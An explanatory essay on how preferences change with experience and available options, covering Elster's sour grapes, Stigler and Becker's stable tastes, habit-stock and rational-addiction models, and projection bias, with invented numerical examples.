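# How preferences change with experience and with the available options, and whether the change lasts

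## What it means for a preference to change

Preference change is a change over time in how an agent ranks the things it could have or do. For example, a child who wants to be a firefighter may grow up to prefer accountancy, and someone who loves meat at twenty may be unable to stand it at sixty. Economists, philosophers and psychologists study such changes, but for most of the history of decision theory (the study of how a rational agent chooses), theorists took the agent's preferences as given and asked which option served them best. The philosophers Strohmaier and Messerli argue in *Preference Change* (2023) that this leaves a gap in any account of people as agents, because people did not always want what they want now.

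### Rankings, utilities, states and options

A preference is a comparison between two things, such as preferring coffee to tea or being indifferent between them. A preference ordering is an agent's ranking of all the alternatives from best to worst, with ties allowed. Theorists usually require it to be complete, so that the agent can compare every pair, and transitive, so that anyone who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water also prefers coffee to water. Real people's preferences often don't meet these requirements. Hardly anyone has ranked every film on a streaming service, for example, and a viewer who settles on an order has gained preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli count this as a change too.

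Because of transitivity, preferences seldom change one at a time. Suppose the coffee drinker now prefers water to coffee. The new ordering might be either tea, water, coffee or water, coffee, tea, and we cannot tell which from the reported change alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates the same difficulty with three brands of mustard.

A utility function represents an ordering with numbers. If only the order of the numbers has meaning, the utility is ordinal, so 3, 2 and 1 for coffee, tea and water represent the same preferences as 100, 2 and 1. If the size of the differences also has meaning, the utility is cardinal. Researchers usually measure cardinal utility with gambles. For example, they might assign coffee a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0, then offer a drinker either tea for certain or a gamble that yields coffee with probability *p*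 and water otherwise. If the drinker finds the two equally good when *p* is 0.8, tea has a utility of 0.8. If the drinker's point of indifference later falls to 0.3, tea has lost much of its appeal, but an ordinal utility function would not show the change because tea still ranks between coffee and water.

The agent's personal state is its situation and history, such as where it lives, what it has eaten, which illnesses it has had and how long it has practised the piano. The feasible set is the set of options open to it at a given time. Friends going out to dinner might have three restaurants in their feasible set if they walk and five if they have a car. If they drive to one they couldn't have reached on foot, their preferences need not have changed, because they may have ranked it first all along.

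That description assumes that a preference is something more than a choice, which some economists deny. In the strictest version of "revealed preference" theory, saying that someone prefers A to B means only that the person never picks B when A is available. Strohmaier and Messerli reject this view because a redescription of behaviour could not explain that behaviour. They treat preferences as mental states that cause choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which prize to win in a lottery. This second argument matters for the study of preference change because, if preferences were only patterns in actual choices, it would make little sense to ask whether someone who has lost an option still wants it.

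### Derived and fundamental change

Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish derived preferences, which rest on other preferences together with beliefs, from fundamental preferences, which do not. They use the example of someone offering you either of two lottery tickets. You are indifferent until you learn that one is this week's winner, and then you want that one. The new information changed your derived preference between the tickets but not your fundamental preference for a winning ticket.

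An observer can easily confuse a change in beliefs with a change in wants. In another of their examples, a student decides whether to apply to a university. Acceptance is worth 20, rejection is worth −10, not applying is worth 0, and the chance of acceptance is 40 per cent. Applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2, so the student applies. If the student learns that the chance is only 30 per cent, applying is worth 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1, and the student doesn't apply. If the chance stays at 40 per cent but the student cares less about university, so that acceptance is worth 12.5, applying is worth 0.4 × 12.5 − 0.6 × 10 = −1, and the student again doesn't apply. The behaviour is the same in both cases, although the student's wants have changed only in the second.

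A preference change is derived when a new belief justifies the new preference, given what the agent already wanted. Information can also change a preference without justifying the change. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who receives a letter about the death of someone they loved and afterwards no longer cares for company. The news changes the person's preference by shocking them, not by giving them a reason to think parties less enjoyable than before.

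It is not obvious that any preferences are fundamental, since even a liking for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs, as the philosopher Richard Bradley has pointed out. *Preference Change* answers that if every preference rested on another, the chain of reasons would either go on forever, which a finite mind could not store, or turn in a circle. Someone would prefer philosophy to finance because they prefer thought to money, and prefer thought to money because they prefer philosophy to finance. It is more natural to suppose that the chain stops somewhere, often at a brute taste such as a fondness for the smell of old books. This seems right, but it does not show where a given person's chain stops. If one believer obeys God because they want to do good, and another does good because they want to obey God, the same change of heart could be fundamental in one of them and derived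 in the other.

### The case for stable tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that explaining behaviour does not require changes of taste. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, they argued, an economist should look for a change in prices or incomes, defined broadly enough to include skill, time and information. They had a practical objection to explanations based on changing tastes, which was that they end the inquiry just where it becomes interesting.

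Their method was to place the stable preferences one level down. People do not want market goods as such, on this account, but "commodities" that they produce at home out of goods, time and skill. Take the person who likes good music more the more of it they hear. What that person wants is music appreciation, *M*, which depends on the time spent listening, *t*, and on a stock of musical skill, *S*:

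*M* = *M*(*t*, *S*)

Past listening and education build up *S*. As *S* grows, each unit of appreciation takes less listening time, so the person consumes more appreciation. Their underlying wish for appreciation, relative to everything else, does not change.

Heroin works the opposite way. The commodity is euphoria, and the more of it a user has had, the more heroin it takes to produce the same amount later. If a dose that once gave ten units of euphoria now gives five, a user who cuts back from ten units to eight needs 1.6 doses instead of one. Heroin use therefore rises while euphoria falls, as long as the user's demand for euphoria doesn't fall much as its cost rises. The explanation of fashion is similar. People's desire for social distinction stays the same, but shoulder pads provided that distinction in one decade and not in the next.

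Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis can't be proved directly, and they asked readers to judge it by its results. One result is that a tax should only slightly reduce addicts' use of a harmful good such as heroin, but reduce consumption of a beneficially addictive good such as music much more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely gave up discussing preference change because of their paper.

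Strohmaier and Messerli reply that finding a stable-taste model that fits some behaviour is not a reason to believe the model, since very different models can fit the same data. Sometimes there is independent evidence about the cause of the behaviour. Heroin, for example, alters the nervous system, and if preferences are states of that system, it would be surprising if none of them changed. The same holds for growing up, and perhaps for pregnancy. The stable-taste model is also not always simpler. It has to add euphoria, a stock of euphoria capital and an assumption about demand, and these additions can be as ad hoc as the change of taste they replace.

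A different objection applies to treating every change of preference as the arrival of information. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) points out that an agent who only learns must revise its beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The agent must therefore have given some probability beforehand to every outcome that later matters, and could never have been unaware of one. It would also never need to protect itself against its own later wants, as a recovering alcoholic may do by staying out of a bar. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) gives the example of a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes the rest of his life to charity. It is hard to say what he could have learned from the crash that would explain the change.

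These objections to the stable-taste view are strongest for advertising, where the supposed change is in beliefs, and weakest for music, where the change is in a skill. For music the dispute is partly about words, since Stigler and Becker themselves allow that one could equally well say that the marginal utility of time spent on music rises with exposure. Whether or not some deeper want stays the same, the listener's ranking of an hour of Bach against an hour of television has changed because of what the listener did before, which is enough to make the change worth studying.

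### Impatience and satiation

Some reversals that look like preference change result simply from the passage of time. A person may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days to one in 50. If nothing else happens, the person will switch to the single apple when day 50 comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the same pattern in people who always plan to save for retirement but prefer one more small indulgence each time they have a chance to save.

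A constant discount rate cannot produce this reversal. It reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each day of delay, so pushing both rewards back by 50 days doesn't change their order. A rule can produce the reversal if each extra day of delay reduces the value by a smaller proportion than the day before. Suppose the person divides the number of apples by 1 + 2*d*, where *d* is the delay in days. Today, one apple now is worth 1 and two tomorrow are worth 0.67. At delays of 50 and 51 days, the values are about 0.010 and 0.019, so the larger reward wins. The person's ranking of the two rewards reverses as their dates approach, but the rule is the same on day 50 as on day 0. If the person became more impatient after an illness, the rule itself would have changed.

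Satiation is easier to distinguish from a change in preference. After two slices of cake, most people would rather have coffee than a third slice, though they began by wanting cake more than coffee. Their ranking of whole meals need not have changed, since they could have preferred one slice to one coffee, and two slices with coffee to three slices without, all along. The economist Alfred Marshall, whom Stigler and Becker quote, noted that the law that each further unit of a good adds less utility assumes that no time passes in which the person's tastes could change. A growing love of music therefore falls outside the law and is not an exception to it.

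### Three uses of "state-dependent"

The phrase "state-dependent" causes much confusion in this literature. In decision theory, the state is usually a state of nature, such as whether it rains. Leonard Savage's framework requires the utility of a consequence to be the same in every such state, and critics have objected that an umbrella is worth more when it rains. Gérard Debreu formalized preferences that vary in this way, and *Stochastic Dynamic Utilities and Intertemporal Preferences* (Maggis and Maran, 2020) extends his treatment to choices over time. State dependence of this kind does not require any change of preference, because an agent can keep one fixed ordering for life and still value umbrellas according to the weather.

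Economists who study repeated choices call persistence "state dependence." Shoppers who bought a brand last week are more likely to buy it this week. The earlier purchase may have caused this, or they may have liked the brand all along.

In the study of preference change, the state is the agent's own situation and history, the personal state defined above. A change in preferences is state-dependent if the agent's personal state caused it, and possibility-dependent if it comes from which options are, were or seem to be open. This distinction goes back to the social theorist Jon Elster. Researchers in this field do not always use the terms this way. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014), in an experiment also titled *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, describe their framework as state-dependent, but they randomly varied people's opportunities to see whether attitudes to risk, competitiveness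 and confidence would shift. Opportunities belong to the feasible set, so a change they caused would be possibility-dependent.

Suppose a nurse who preferred day shifts comes to prefer nights after a year of working them. Sleeping in the daytime and making friends on the ward may have caused the change. Or the nurse may have stopped wanting day shifts because the hospital had none to offer. Either way, the new preference might disappear within weeks of a return to the old conditions, or it might last. Understanding any such change therefore requires finding out what caused it and whether the old preference would return if the old circumstances did.

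## Telling the effect of the state from the effect of the options

The nurse who came to prefer nights had worked them for a year, and may also have had no day shifts to choose during that time. In *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, Elster (1982) separated the effect of a person's state from the effect of their options, though only in passing. He asks why a utilitarian should try to satisfy people's wants if people trim their wants to fit their prospects, like the fox who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. For most of the essay, he treats such wants as products of the feasible set, the options open to a person. At the end of one section, he concedes that it may be more natural to say that the person's actual state induces them, and adds that the distinction is "only a conceptual one".

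A chapter on the same theme in Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) opens with the same question in almost the same words. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin reviewed the book at length in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (1991). He uses the labels "state-dependency" and "possibility-dependency" and complains that Elster introduces the distinction late, on page 122 of a chapter that begins on page 109. By Mongin's account, Elster accepts there that the fox's preference changes in response to the feasible set. The height of the grapes matters only because it puts them out of the fox's reach.

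In Mongin's view, the delay led to at least one mistake. Elster's example of the opposite of sour grapes is a person who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London. Elster says the feasible set shapes this person's wants. But the person can leave either city for the other, so the options are the same in both. Only the location differs, which makes this a case of state-dependence. Mongin thinks the proper counterpart to the fox is the person who finds the grass greener on the other side of the fence, because the fence limits that person's options and so shapes the preference.

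Mongin's correction seems right if the options are places to live over the next few years. But if they are places to have dinner tonight, a person in Paris and a person in London have different restaurants to choose from, so their feasible sets differ. A description of someone's options therefore has to include a time horizon.

### Preferences as a function of two things

Let *X* be the set of all alternatives that an agent can rank, *s* its personal state, and *F* the set of alternatives in *X* that it can choose. *R*(*s*, *F*) is the agent's preference ordering in state *s* when its options are *F*. This ordering covers all of *X*, including alternatives that the agent cannot choose, such as the grapes that the fox in the fable cannot reach.

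- Preferences are purely state-dependent if *R*(*s*, *F*) = *R*(*s*, *F*′) for every state and every pair of feasible sets, but *R*(*s*, *F*) ≠ *R*(*s*′, *F*) for some pair of states.
- Preferences are purely possibility-dependent if *R*(*s*, *F*) = *R*(*s*′, *F*) for every feasible set and every pair of states, but *R*(*s*, *F*) ≠ *R*(*s*, *F*′) for some pair of feasible sets.
- In the mixed case, a change of state alone sometimes alters the ordering, and so does a change of options alone.

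If neither the state nor the available options ever change the ordering, tastes are stable in the sense that Stigler and Becker defended. The notation adapts Mongin's proposal to let preferences over consequences depend on the available actions, on the state that has come about, or on both. To illustrate dependence on both, he rewrites the story of the two cities so that the traveller misses London when in Paris and no longer able to leave. He also quotes a nineteenth-century French saying that the Republic was beautiful in the days of the Empire.

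*F* must stand for the options the agent believes it has. Elster traces the fox's judgement to its conviction that it will not get the grapes, and a fox that wrongly thought them out of reach would presumably reason the same way. Likewise, a worker who doesn't know that the road out of the village has been closed for a week has, for this purpose, the same options as before. If past options matter too, *F* must also record which options were open earlier.

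A harder problem is that the definitions compare two orderings of the same alternatives, and an agent may be unable to rank some of them in one of the two conditions. Mongin grants that shoppers can rank baskets of goods they can't afford. He is less comfortable with Elster's main historical example, in which people rank pre-industrial and industrial society both before and after the Industrial Revolution, because villagers in 1750 would have had to foresee industrial society. *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes* (Hill 2007) treats the problem as part of the wider difficulty of relating decisions an agent makes in different situations. One modest solution is to restrict *X* to alternatives that the agent can conceive of in both conditions. A villager who dislikes factories when he first hears of them has acquired a preference, and we can't use *R*(*s*, *F*) to determine whether the new surroundings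 reversed an old one.

### The farm worker and the closed road

Elster's essay includes a case in which both causes could apply. A farm labourer earns less than a factory worker but stays in the countryside, perhaps because he likes being his own master. Economists would usually infer that moving him to the city would make him worse off. Elster quotes the economist Amartya Sen's reply that preferences about where to live come largely from past experience, so a worker who is reluctant to move may not dislike the city forever.

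The following invented numbers show one worker's utility for city life minus their utility for country life, in four conditions. A positive number means the worker prefers the city.

| Where the worker lives | Moving to the other place is possible | Moving to the other place is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Country | −2 | −5 |
| City | +1 | +4 |

We can compare these differences only if they share a unit. Suppose one unit is what an extra £10 a week is worth to the worker, and that this value is the same in all four conditions. A worker at −2 would then need an extra £20 a week in the city to find the two places equally good.

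The difference between the rows within one column is the effect of location. With the exit open, living in the city instead of the country raises the number from −2 to +1, a shift of 3 towards the city. With the exit closed, it raises the number from −5 to +4, a shift of 9. The difference between the columns within one row is the effect of closing the exit, which lowers the number by 3 in the country and raises it by 3 in the city.

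An investigator who averaged these last two figures would get zero and might conclude that closing the exit has no effect. In fact it has the same effect in both places, which is to make the worker 3 units fonder of wherever the worker already is. A formula makes this easier to see. Let *L* be +1 in the city and −1 in the country, and let *C* be 1 if the exit is closed and 0 if it is open. The number in each cell is then

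−0.5 + *L* × (1.5 + 3*C*)

The worker has a slight standing preference for the country (0.5), an attachment to the current home (1.5), and a further attachment that appears only when leaving is impossible (3).

Now suppose that the worker moves from the country to the city while the exit is open, and finds on arriving that there is no way back. The number rises from −2 to +4, a total shift of 6. How much of that shift is due to location depends on whether the exit is open or closed when the location changes. In this case, the move adds 3 (−2 to +1) and losing the way back adds another 3 (+1 to +4). If the exit had closed first and someone had then transferred the worker to the city, the closing would have subtracted 3 (−2 to −5) and the move would have added 9 (−5 to +4).

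The example also shows that a ranking of too few alternatives can miss an effect that is present in the utility function. The worker prefers the country in both cells of the top row and the city in both cells of the bottom row. If *X* contains only "city" and "country", *R* changes with location and never with the exit, so the worker's ordering counts as purely state-dependent. Adding wages to the alternatives shows that the preferences were already mixed. If a country worker is offered a city job that pays £30 a week more, which is worth 3 units, the worker prefers the city job when the exit is open (−2 + 3 = +1) and prefers to stay when it is closed (−5 + 3 = −2).

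### Whether the distinction is "only a conceptual one"

Elster supports this claim by pointing out that "living in the city" is a coarse description. There are many ways to live in the city and many ways to farm in the countryside, and people can choose among those available where they live. Elster argues that "the city induces a preference for the city" is shorthand for saying that a person whose options are city lives comes to rank some city life first. The same person may still prefer some country lives to some city lives.

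Suppose a person can choose between being a tram driver and a factory hand when in the city, and between being a dairy farmer and a ploughman when in the country. In the city, they might rank the four lives, from best to worst, as tram driver, dairy farmer, factory hand, ploughman. In the country, they might rank them as dairy farmer, tram driver, ploughman, factory hand. Because the place and the options change together, we can attribute the change in ranking to either one, and both descriptions fit all the facts.

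This argument works as long as each state comes with exactly one feasible set, because *s* then determines *F*, and *R*(*s*, *F*) depends in effect on a single variable. But the same state often comes with different feasible sets. Two people can live in the same street and do the same work while only one of them has a farm to go back to. Mongin finds the same mistake, assuming that the state fixes the options, in the story of Paris and London, where being in Paris seems to mean being able to stay only in Paris. The farm worker's table has two columns because the exit can be open or closed in either place, and the place alone doesn't explain the difference between +1 and +4.

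A defender of Elster's claim can answer that the state was still described too coarsely. Living in the city with a way back and living there without one are different states. Let a longer state *s*\* be the pair (*s*, *F*), and define *R*\*(*s*\*) as *R*(*s*, *F*). Situations with different options now have different states, so any change that the options caused is a change that the state caused. This is attractive because *R*\* is a single function of the agent's whole situation, and nobody has to decide which parts to leave out.

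Counting the options as part of the state works for any preferences, but it makes "all preference change is state-dependent" true by definition, so no observation could count against it. Theorists can also do the reverse and count the state as part of the options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they mean to keep warm or to build a shelter, so theorists have some freedom in how they define the alternatives. If "staying in the city" and "moving to the city" are separate alternatives, a worker in the country never has the option of staying in the city. Every change of location then changes the options, and all preference change is possibility-dependent by definition.

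The redescription loses predictive power, especially about options that nobody takes. Suppose the road back to the country has been closed for years, and a planner learns that a city worker would need £40 a week more to prefer the country. Pure state-dependence implies that the figure will still be £40 after the road reopens, since the worker's own situation is unchanged. That prediction is false in the invented example, where the figure falls to £10. The longer description of the state gives no prediction, because it counts the city with an open road as a new state, and the worker's preferences in the old state put no limit on those in the new one.

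A record of the worker's choices would not show the difference. The worker stays in the city while the road is closed because there is no alternative, and stays after it opens because +1 is still positive. But opening the road cuts the worker's price for leaving by three quarters, even though the worker never uses it. If country wages then rose by £20, the worker would leave, and a planner who relied on the old figure would wrongly expect the worker to stay.

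The same loss affects the standard economic theory of choice, which, as Mongin points out, gets definite results only by holding either preferences or the available options fixed. Demand theory, for example, applies a shopper's existing preferences to the smaller set of baskets they can afford after a price rise, and so predicts how they will respond. If each new price puts the shopper in a new state that may bring new preferences, the theory can no longer make this prediction.

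Adding to a description can still be reasonable. According to *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016), economists have dealt with unstable preferences mostly by adding arguments to the utility function. A model of habit, for example, adds past consumption. It is informative if it also specifies how past consumption affects present wants, because data could then contradict it. One could also write the feasible set into the state and add a similar rule, such as "closing the exit adds 3 units to the current home". But that rule refers to the options separately from the rest of the state, so it brings back the distinction between state and options.

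Elster also relies on separating the state from the options. His test for whether preferences are autonomous (the agent's own) compares an agent's rankings under two different feasible sets. Elsewhere in the essay he compares two people who want and are free to do the same things, and says that one of them is freer if that person is also free *not* to do them. Both comparisons require varying the options while keeping other things equal. So it is hard to agree that the distinction is only conceptual, since it is an empirical matter unless the state and the options always change together.

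### Why ordinary observation confuses the two

In everyday life, a person's state and options usually change together. People who move to a city get a flat and workmates there and come to like noise, while also gaining access to city jobs and losing their farm tenancy. The most obvious comparison in the farm worker's table, between country people who can't leave and city people who can't return, gives a difference of 9. An observer would probably attribute all of it to the experience of city life, but when both groups are free to move, location accounts for a difference of only 3.

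Economists face a similar problem in explaining why preferences change over time. Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior*, distinguish changes caused by the passage of time alone from "state-dependent" ones, caused by changes in visceral or environmental conditions. Their second category may contain both of Elster's, since an environment includes the options it offers. *The Behavioral Economics of Intrapersonal Conflict* (2021) argues that an outside observer can hardly tell which kind of change has happened, even if a fully rational agent could. The difference matters for policy, because an economist who attributes the change to impatience will tend to favor what people wanted when they decided, while one who attributes it to a change of state will favor what they want when they consume.

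Comparing people who have different options is not enough to separate the two causes, because preferences also affect options. Elster gives the example of couples who marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Their attachment came before the barrier, although the barrier may later help to sustain it. Similarly, the workers who sell their farms when they move to the city may be the ones who already liked the city most. If so, people who cannot go back would be fonder of the city than those who can, even if losing the option to return had no effect on anyone.

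To isolate the effect of the options, one needs a change in *F* that the person didn't choose and that leaves *s* alone. For example, a government could hold a lottery among city workers for the right to return to the land, and an interviewer could ask winners and losers about both places the next day, before anyone has moved. On the invented numbers, the winners would average +1 and the losers +4. To isolate the effect of location, one needs a change in *s* that the person didn't choose and that leaves *F* alone. An employer could post randomly chosen country workers to the city for a year with a guaranteed right to return, and leave the others at home with a guaranteed right to move. Comparing these two groups would give the shift of 3 in the column for open exits. Neither study on its own would show that the shift is 9 when the exits are closed, because that requires observing all four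 cells.

There is some evidence of the first kind. *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons* (Kay, Jiminez and Jost, 2002) reports two studies in which people adjusted how desirable they judged a future event, and describes a tendency to bring preferences into line with expectations. Experience of the outcome could not have caused the adjustment, because the event had not yet happened. But an expected event is not quite the same as an option, since people can expect things they have no choice about.

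Even a lottery would not keep the personal state completely constant, because losing is itself an experience. A worker who is angry about losing may speak badly of the countryside or the government for that reason alone. A third group who received equally unwelcome news that didn't change their options, such as a small tax bill, would help to show how much of the effect was disappointment. If researchers wait a year to ask, the losers will have made fewer visits home and more friends in the city, so their state will have changed along with their options. Asking the next day avoids this, but may miss resignation that takes months to develop.

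It is also hard to measure how much workers who can't leave the city would pay to leave. Their choices can't show it, and what they tell an interviewer may not be what they would do. An economist might try to give them a reason to answer truthfully by promising that one worker in a hundred, drawn at random, will get to act on their answer. But this gives every worker a small chance of leaving. That hardly matters if a small chance has only a small effect on preferences, but if people resign themselves only when they have no hope at all, the promise could undo the change the economist set out to measure.

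## How the state an agent has reached changes its preferences

Most formal models of how a person's state changes their preferences concern one part of that state, past consumption. In these models, what a person consumes leaves a trace that fades with time, and whatever remains affects how much the person wants the same thing later.

### The habit stock

Economists represent this trace by a habit stock, *S*, which is a running total of past consumption. In each period a fixed share of it, *d*, disappears. If *c*(*t*) is consumption in period *t*, then

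*S*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *d*)*S*(*t*) + *c*(*t*)

The person's utility, *u*(*c*, *S*), depends both on what they consume now and on the stock they bring with them.

As an invented example, take an office worker who first tries coffee when a café opens downstairs. Let *c* be the number of cups a day, let each period last a week, and suppose that half of the stock fades every week. The worker's daily utility, in pounds, is

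*u*(*c*, *S*) = (3 + 0.25*S*)*c* − 0.5*c*² − *S*

The first term is the pleasure of drinking coffee, which grows with the habit. The second makes each further cup worth less than the one before. The last is the poor sleep and headaches that past coffee causes, valued at £1 a day for each unit of stock. Coffee costs £1 a cup, and the worker drinks until the value of a little more equals its price. That happens when 3 + 0.25*S* − *c* = 1, so the worker drinks 2 + 0.25*S* cups a day.

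| Week | Habit stock | Cups a day | Utility minus the cost of coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 4.63 | 3.16 | 0.36 |

In week 3, for example, the stock is 3.5, which is half of week 2's stock of 2 plus the 2.5 cups a day drunk in week 2. Consumption eventually settles at four cups a day and the stock at 8. The worker's net utility is then zero, the same as for someone who has never drunk coffee. But a worker with a stock of 8 who stopped drinking coffee would have a net utility of −8 in the first week.

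Becker and Murphy (1988) note in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* that studies of harmful addictions usually find both reinforcement, meaning that more consumption now leads to more later, and tolerance, meaning that the same amount satisfies less after heavy past use. The example has both effects. Tolerance lowers the net value of two cups a day from £2 in the first week to £1 in the second.

The worker's preferences have changed in the sense that the ranking of the two options has reversed. In week 1 the worker would rather buy two cups a day than four (net utilities of 2 and 0), but with a stock of 8 would rather buy four than two (0 and −2). The price and the options are the same, so the change in personal state caused the reversal. As with Stigler and Becker's music lover, one can still call the preferences stable at a deeper level, and Becker and Murphy do so because the function *u*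 never changes.

In some models, people care about the difference between their consumption and the stock, and in others about the ratio. If one person is used to spending £2,000 a month and another £20,000, and each spends £200 more, the difference is the same, but the first is 10 per cent above their habit and the second only 1 per cent. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes both versions, and one in which the stock fades at a rate that depends on outside circumstances, so that habits can form faster in a crisis.

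The habit may also be for something in a product rather than for the product itself. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (2026) divides the characteristics of goods into those that form habits and those that don't. The office worker could then have a stock of caffeine but none of café visits, in which case strong tea would satisfy the habit as well as coffee does. Things other than consumption can also contribute to the stock. Becker and Murphy add a term for life events such as divorce or job loss, because otherwise all teenagers who had never smoked would have the same stock, zero, and would be equally likely to start.

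### Consumers who don't look ahead

The office worker in the table never considers how drinking coffee today will affect what they want next week. Becker and Murphy attribute this kind of short-sightedness to the consumers in two earlier models, from Pollak's *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions* (1970) and von Weizsäcker's *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* (1971).

Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, later set out a general version. A person's tastes are a list of numbers, *q*, and the basket of goods they consume is *x*. Tastes change according to

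d*q*/d*t* = *Qx* − α*q*

where *Q* determines how strongly each good feeds each taste and α how quickly tastes fade. At every moment the person picks the affordable basket that is best by current tastes. If the basket stays the same, tastes settle at *Qx*/α, just as the coffee stock settles at four cups divided by one half. The list can contain more tastes than there are goods, so coffee could feed both a craving that fades in days and a fondness that lasts for years. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences "adaptive" and sees a close relation to Elster's use of the word. But the equation contains what the person consumes and not what they could have consumed, so on Elster's own distinction the change is state-dependent.

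Even when studying only the long run, economists can't in general treat a person whose tastes change as one whose tastes are constant. Von Weizsäcker conjectured in 1971 that the purchases people settle into, once their habits have adjusted, would look as if they came from a single fixed utility function. He had proved a result of this kind for two goods, but Pollak gave a counterexample to the conjecture in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*.

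### Consumers who do

Becker and Murphy's consumers foresee the whole process. They choose a path of consumption over their lifetime to maximise

∫ e^(−σ*t*) *u*(*y*(*t*), *c*(*t*), *S*(*t*)) d*t*

subject to their lifetime budget. Here *y* stands for all other goods, and σ is the rate at which they discount the future. The stock grows by *c* − δ*S* at each moment, which is the law for *S* in continuous time, with δ as the rate of fading.

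A person who plans this way considers what Becker and Murphy call the full price of a good, which is the shop price plus the value of the future harm from consuming it, or minus the value of the future benefit if the habit is a good one, such as jogging. Suppose the office worker plans for only two weeks and weights them equally. Each daily cup in week 1 adds one unit to the stock in week 2. That unit costs £1 in headaches, but it also makes each cup in week 2 worth 25p more. The best plan is 1.6 cups a day in week 1 and 2.4 in week 2. The future cost of a cup in week 1 is then £1 − 2.4 × 25p = 40p, so its full price is £1.40. The short-sighted worker drinks 2 cups a day in week 1 and 2.5 in week 2, and ends up slightly worse off, with a total of 3.13 over the two weeks instead of 3.20.

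Both workers drink more in the second week than in the first, so rising consumption doesn't show whether someone looks ahead, but their response to an announced price change can. If the café says in week 1 that the price will rise by 75p in week 2, the foresighted worker immediately cuts down from 1.6 cups to 1.4, because the habit will be worth less in week 2. The short-sighted worker drinks 2 cups until the price rises. Becker and Murphy propose this reaction to expected prices as a major way to tell the two kinds of consumer apart.

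Becker and Murphy also cite the fall in smoking after the Surgeon General's first report on it in 1964. By one estimate, cigarette consumption per person in the United States had fallen by 34 per cent 11 years later. They think this refutes the view that most smokers ignore the future. It is evidence that smokers don't completely ignore their future health. But a person can fear getting lung cancer at sixty and still have no idea how badly they will want a cigarette next month, and only foresight about those cravings concerns preference change.

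Becker and Murphy's model also has difficulty explaining why people often try to limit their own consumption. Yuengert (1999), in *Rational Choice with Passion*, cites a survey in which 73 per cent of American women who smoked said they wanted to quit, and points out that some people deliberately buy smaller packets at a higher price per unit. Addicts in the model are already following the best plan open to them, so they have no reason to make that plan harder to carry out.

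The two approaches also disagree about what utility numbers mean. Becker and Murphy add up utilities from times when the stock was different, which makes sense only if a unit of utility before the habit equals a unit after it. Von Weizsäcker says utilities under different tastes are not comparable, so in his view the last column of the coffee table doesn't show that the worker is worse off in week 4 than in week 1. The column for cups a day is still correct.

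### When past use raises or lowers present use

In the coffee example, each unit of stock adds 25p to the value of another cup. An effect of this kind is enough to make past drinking increase present drinking in a short-sighted person, but not in a foresighted one, because the full price may also rise. If each extra unit of stock does more harm than the last, someone who already drinks a lot has more reason to hold back.

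Becker and Murphy say that consumption shows "adjacent complementarity" when the first effect is larger, so that more past consumption leads to more now. Let *g* be the amount by which a unit of stock raises the value of another cup, and let *h* be the amount by which it raises the harm done by the next unit. Near a level at which consumption stays constant, and if discounting matches the interest rate, the condition is

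(σ + 2δ)*g* > *h*

With σ = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and *g* = 0.25, the left side is 0.275. If *h* is 0.1, a person with a larger stock drinks more. If *h* is 0.4, that person drinks less, even though each cup gives more pleasure than it would have without the habit. A high σ makes the condition easier to meet because the person cares less about the harm, so the model predicts that people who care little about the future are more prone to harmful addictions. A high δ also makes it easier to meet because the harm passes sooner. When the complementarity is very strong, consumption can move away from a threshold instead of settling down, which affects whether a habit can be undone.

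Satiation is the opposite case, in which past use lowers the value of present use. Suppose someone likes a new restaurant but tires of it, so each unit of stock subtracts 25p from the value of another visit. If the other numbers stay the same and the person is short-sighted, weekly visits go 2, 1.5, 1.38, 1.34 and settle at 1.33. The same rule for how the stock changes can therefore produce growing appetite or growing boredom, depending on whether the stock adds to or subtracts from the value of a visit. As with the slices of cake, a fixed ranking of whole sequences of visits could explain the boredom.

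### How well people predict their own tastes

Between the consumer who foresees nothing and the one who foresees everything, there is room for someone who knows that their tastes will change but underestimates by how much. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that most people are like this. A person in state *s* who predicts how much they will enjoy *c* in a later state *s*′ arrives at a figure somewhere between the true value, *u*(*c*, *s*′), and the value *c* would have in their present state, *u*(*c*, *s*). The simplest formula with this property is a weighted average:

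predicted utility = (1 − *b*) × *u*(*c*, *s*′) + *b* × *u*(*c*, *s*)

When *b* is 0, the prediction is correct, and when *b* is 1, the person expects no change. If *b* is 0.5, the new coffee drinker who imagines having a stock of 8 expects to want three cups a day but would actually want four. In the two-week problem, this person drinks 1.78 cups a day in week 1, between the perfect planner's 1.6 and the short-sighted worker's 2. They expect to want 2.22 cups in week 2 but then want 2.44. They would also react to the announced price rise, but only half as strongly as the perfect planner. A fall in sales before an announced price rise is therefore evidence of some foresight, but not of the complete foresight that Becker and Murphy assume.

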